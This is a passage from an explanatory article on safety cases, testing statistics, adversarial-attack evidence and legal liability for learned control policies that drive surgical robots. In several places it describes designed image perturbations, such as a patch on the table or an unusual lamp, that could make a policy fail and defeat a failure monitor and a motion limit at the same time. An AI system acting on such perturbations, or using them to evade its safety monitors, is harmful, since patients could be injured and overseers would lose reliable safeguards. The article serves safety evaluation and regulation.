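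Now take a made-up safety case for this policy. Its top claim is that the policy's movements cause a serious injury in fewer than 1 in 1,000 operations. The claim holds only under stated operating conditions:

- The surgeon is stitching healthy bowel, with no active bleeding or heavy smoke, and marks where the needle should enter and leave.
- The robot, endoscope, needle and version of the policy are the ones that the developer tested.
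- The policy runs on a computer beside the patient, and the surgeon is at a console in the same room.

The next table breaks the top claim into sub-claims and compares the evidence each would need with what the studies described so far provide.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The policy places the needle correctly | Thousands of runs on realistic tissue, with depth and force recorded | On a phantom, three policies averaged about 60% success |
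| Motion limits stop a needle that goes too deep | Tests with moving tissue and errors in its stored position | Simulations, and physical tests with large virtual zones |
| A monitor detects failures in time | Tests on endoscope video, with missed failures and delays recorded | 95.6% detected in simulation and on phantoms, with a wrist camera |
| The surgeon can take over safely | Simulator trials in which surgeons don't expect a failure | Nine students pressing a key while watching recordings of a phantom |
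| Nobody can tamper with the video or software unnoticed | Signed frames and updates, and attempted break-ins by outside experts | No published test on a robot running a learned policy |
| An altered image that gets through doesn't lead to serious injury | Attacks designed against the whole system, on tissue, with injury measured | None |

Most of these sub-claims have weak support, and the last has no supporting study. Jin and colleagues found that strong attacks almost always made the policy fail, which is evidence against relying on it alone. Nobody has tested attacks on a system that combines a policy, a monitor, a motion limit and a supervising surgeon.

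Test results for separate safeguards don't show how often the safeguards fail together. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of dangerous movements and the motion limit fails to stop 5%. If these failures are independent, both safeguards fail in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. But an attacker would look for misleading images that cause both failures. If the same image can do so, the safeguards could fail together in as many as 5% of cases, which is twenty times as often.

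A developer couldn't rely on the tamper-proofing claim instead, because a patch on the table or an unusual lamp doesn't involve tampering with the video or software.

### Three thousand runs without a failure

The number in the top claim determines how much testing it needs. Suppose that every run has the same probability p of a serious failure and that the runs are independent. The chance of n runs with no failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p:

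p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To show that the rate of serious failures is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without one. If one occurs, the total rises to about 4,700. The 3 in 3,000 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

A rate of 1 in 1,000 per needle pass would also be far too high, because with 20 passes in an operation, about 2% of patients would suffer a serious injury. Meeting the top claim would require a rate below about 1 in 20,000 per pass, and demonstrating that would take 60,000 passes without a failure.

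The runs also have to be independent. Suppose a laboratory does 3,000 runs on 30 phantoms, 100 on each, and results on the same phantom have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. That is equivalent to about 275 independent runs, which raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Testing on more phantoms would help more than repeating the test on the same ones.

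When a developer updates the control policy, the earlier test runs are strictly evidence only about the earlier version. The developer has to repeat them or show that the change couldn't have affected the result, which is hard to do for a retrained network.

None of this applies to an attacker. Suppose one combination of brightness and contrast makes the policy push the needle too deep, and this combination occurs by chance once in a million runs. Three thousand random runs have about a 0.3% chance of including it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Similarly, on Kalra and colleagues' nut task, Diffusion Policy handled random noise but almost always failed under a designed perturbation of the same size.

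Evidence about attacks has to come from people trying to make the robot fail. A useful report would state what the testers knew about the policy, which images they could change, how long they had, and whether they adapted the attack to the robot's defences. Finding no successful attack would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove the robot is secure, because another team might try a different attack.

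### From phantom to patient

Thousands of runs are feasible on phantoms. At two minutes each, including resetting the scene, 3,000 would take 100 hours. Phantoms are also the right place for the most dangerous tests, such as letting an attack continue until the needle breaks. But a bound from phantom runs applies only to phantoms.

Excised animal tissue adds realistic texture and resistance, and a live animal adds bleeding and breathing. A developer could measure injury there under a microscope, as Barrie and colleagues did for grasping. Each step is slower and more expensive than the last, and live-animal tests need an ethical justification, so developers do fewer runs as the tests become more realistic. Simulation could allow more runs, but it can miss important effects, as the comparison between digital smoke and real fog suggested.

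Before the policy moves anything in a patient, it could run in shadow mode, where it receives live images and computes movements while the surgeon operates. The developer compares the policy's commands with the surgeon's movements. The patient isn't exposed to the policy's mistakes, and the developer can later alter the recorded images and measure how far the commands shift. But the surgeon's movements determine what the camera records, so shadow mode doesn't test how the policy responds after its own errors. Close agreement with the surgeon could therefore make the policy look safer than it is.

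A first trial would then involve a few patients and a reversible subtask, with a surgeon ready to take over. In the United States, a trial of a device with significant risk needs approval from the FDA and an ethics board. In the EU, the MDR governs clinical investigations. The Omnibus also lets developers test high-risk AI in medical devices under real-world conditions before sale, but the MDR's rules still apply. IDEAL, a framework that surgeons use to evaluate new operations and devices, similarly moves from the first patients to larger comparative studies and then long-term monitoring.

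Attacking the robot during a patient's operation would be unethical at any stage. The evidence on attacks will therefore always come from phantoms, tissue, animals and recordings, and someone will have to argue that it carries over to people.

### Who decides, and who is liable?

Most surgeons who write about autonomous robots want a person to stay in charge. Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, expect surgeons to move towards supervision and high-level decisions. In *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery—if regulatory questions addressed*, the *Frontiers in Science* announcement of the article, they call for changes to licensing, device classes and monitoring after approval. Their main worry is that regulators approve a device in a fixed form, whereas AI may keep learning. The concern is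 fair, but rules for systems that keep learning wouldn't have made the policies Jin and colleagues attacked any safer, because those policies had fixed weights.

In a commentary published with the article, Russell Taylor, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, puts more weight on engineering. He wants the robot and the surgical team to share an understanding of the situation and the surgeon's intentions, and he wants a model of the individual patient to keep the robot within protective boundaries. These boundaries would give the patient some protection even when the surgeon reacts too late. How much they would help against altered images depends on whether the patient model gets its information from the same camera as the policy. In another commentary, Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi raise a concern about training, because surgeons need expert judgement to supervise a robot and may not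 develop it if the robot does much of the work.

*Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues), a paper from the US surgeons' society SAGES, divides the legal risk among developers, hospitals and surgeons. A developer may be liable for a poor design, inadequate testing or a missing warning. A hospital may be liable if it uses a system not approved for the purpose or fails to install updates. The surgeon still makes the final decision and can be negligent for following AI advice that a reasonably careful surgeon would have recognised as wrong. The paper recommends certifying surgeons for each AI tool, with training in how it fails, and telling patients what the AI will do and how the surgeon can override it.

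Their reasoning works best for software that gives advice, because the surgeon has time to reject the advice. A learned policy may move the needle before the surgeon notices a problem. If a careful surgeon couldn't have detected an altered image in time, it would be hard to call the surgeon negligent, and more of the blame would probably fall on the developer or the hospital. Hashimoto and colleagues' table of risks includes poisoned training data but not images altered during an operation.

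Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja examined what happens when nobody can identify the attacker. They found that Danish law handles this well because it focuses on the harm and makes little distinction between an accident and an attack. An injured patient can also claim from a public compensation scheme, in which case the manufacturer is no longer a party to the claim. This helps the patient but may give the manufacturer less reason to prevent future attacks. Some of the pressure to prevent them would have to come from regulators, who have broad powers over manufacturers under the MDR.

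In the United States, a patient could have fewer legal claims against a surgical robot's maker if the robot went through premarket approval, which is stricter than 510(k) clearance. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval protects a manufacturer from many state-law claims. Manufacturers of devices cleared through 510(k) generally lack this protection.

The EU has since strengthened the patient's position with a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes cybersecurity a factor in deciding whether a product is defective. If a defect and an outsider's actions together cause an injury, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the patient, so a company whose robot accepted unauthenticated video could not reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker.
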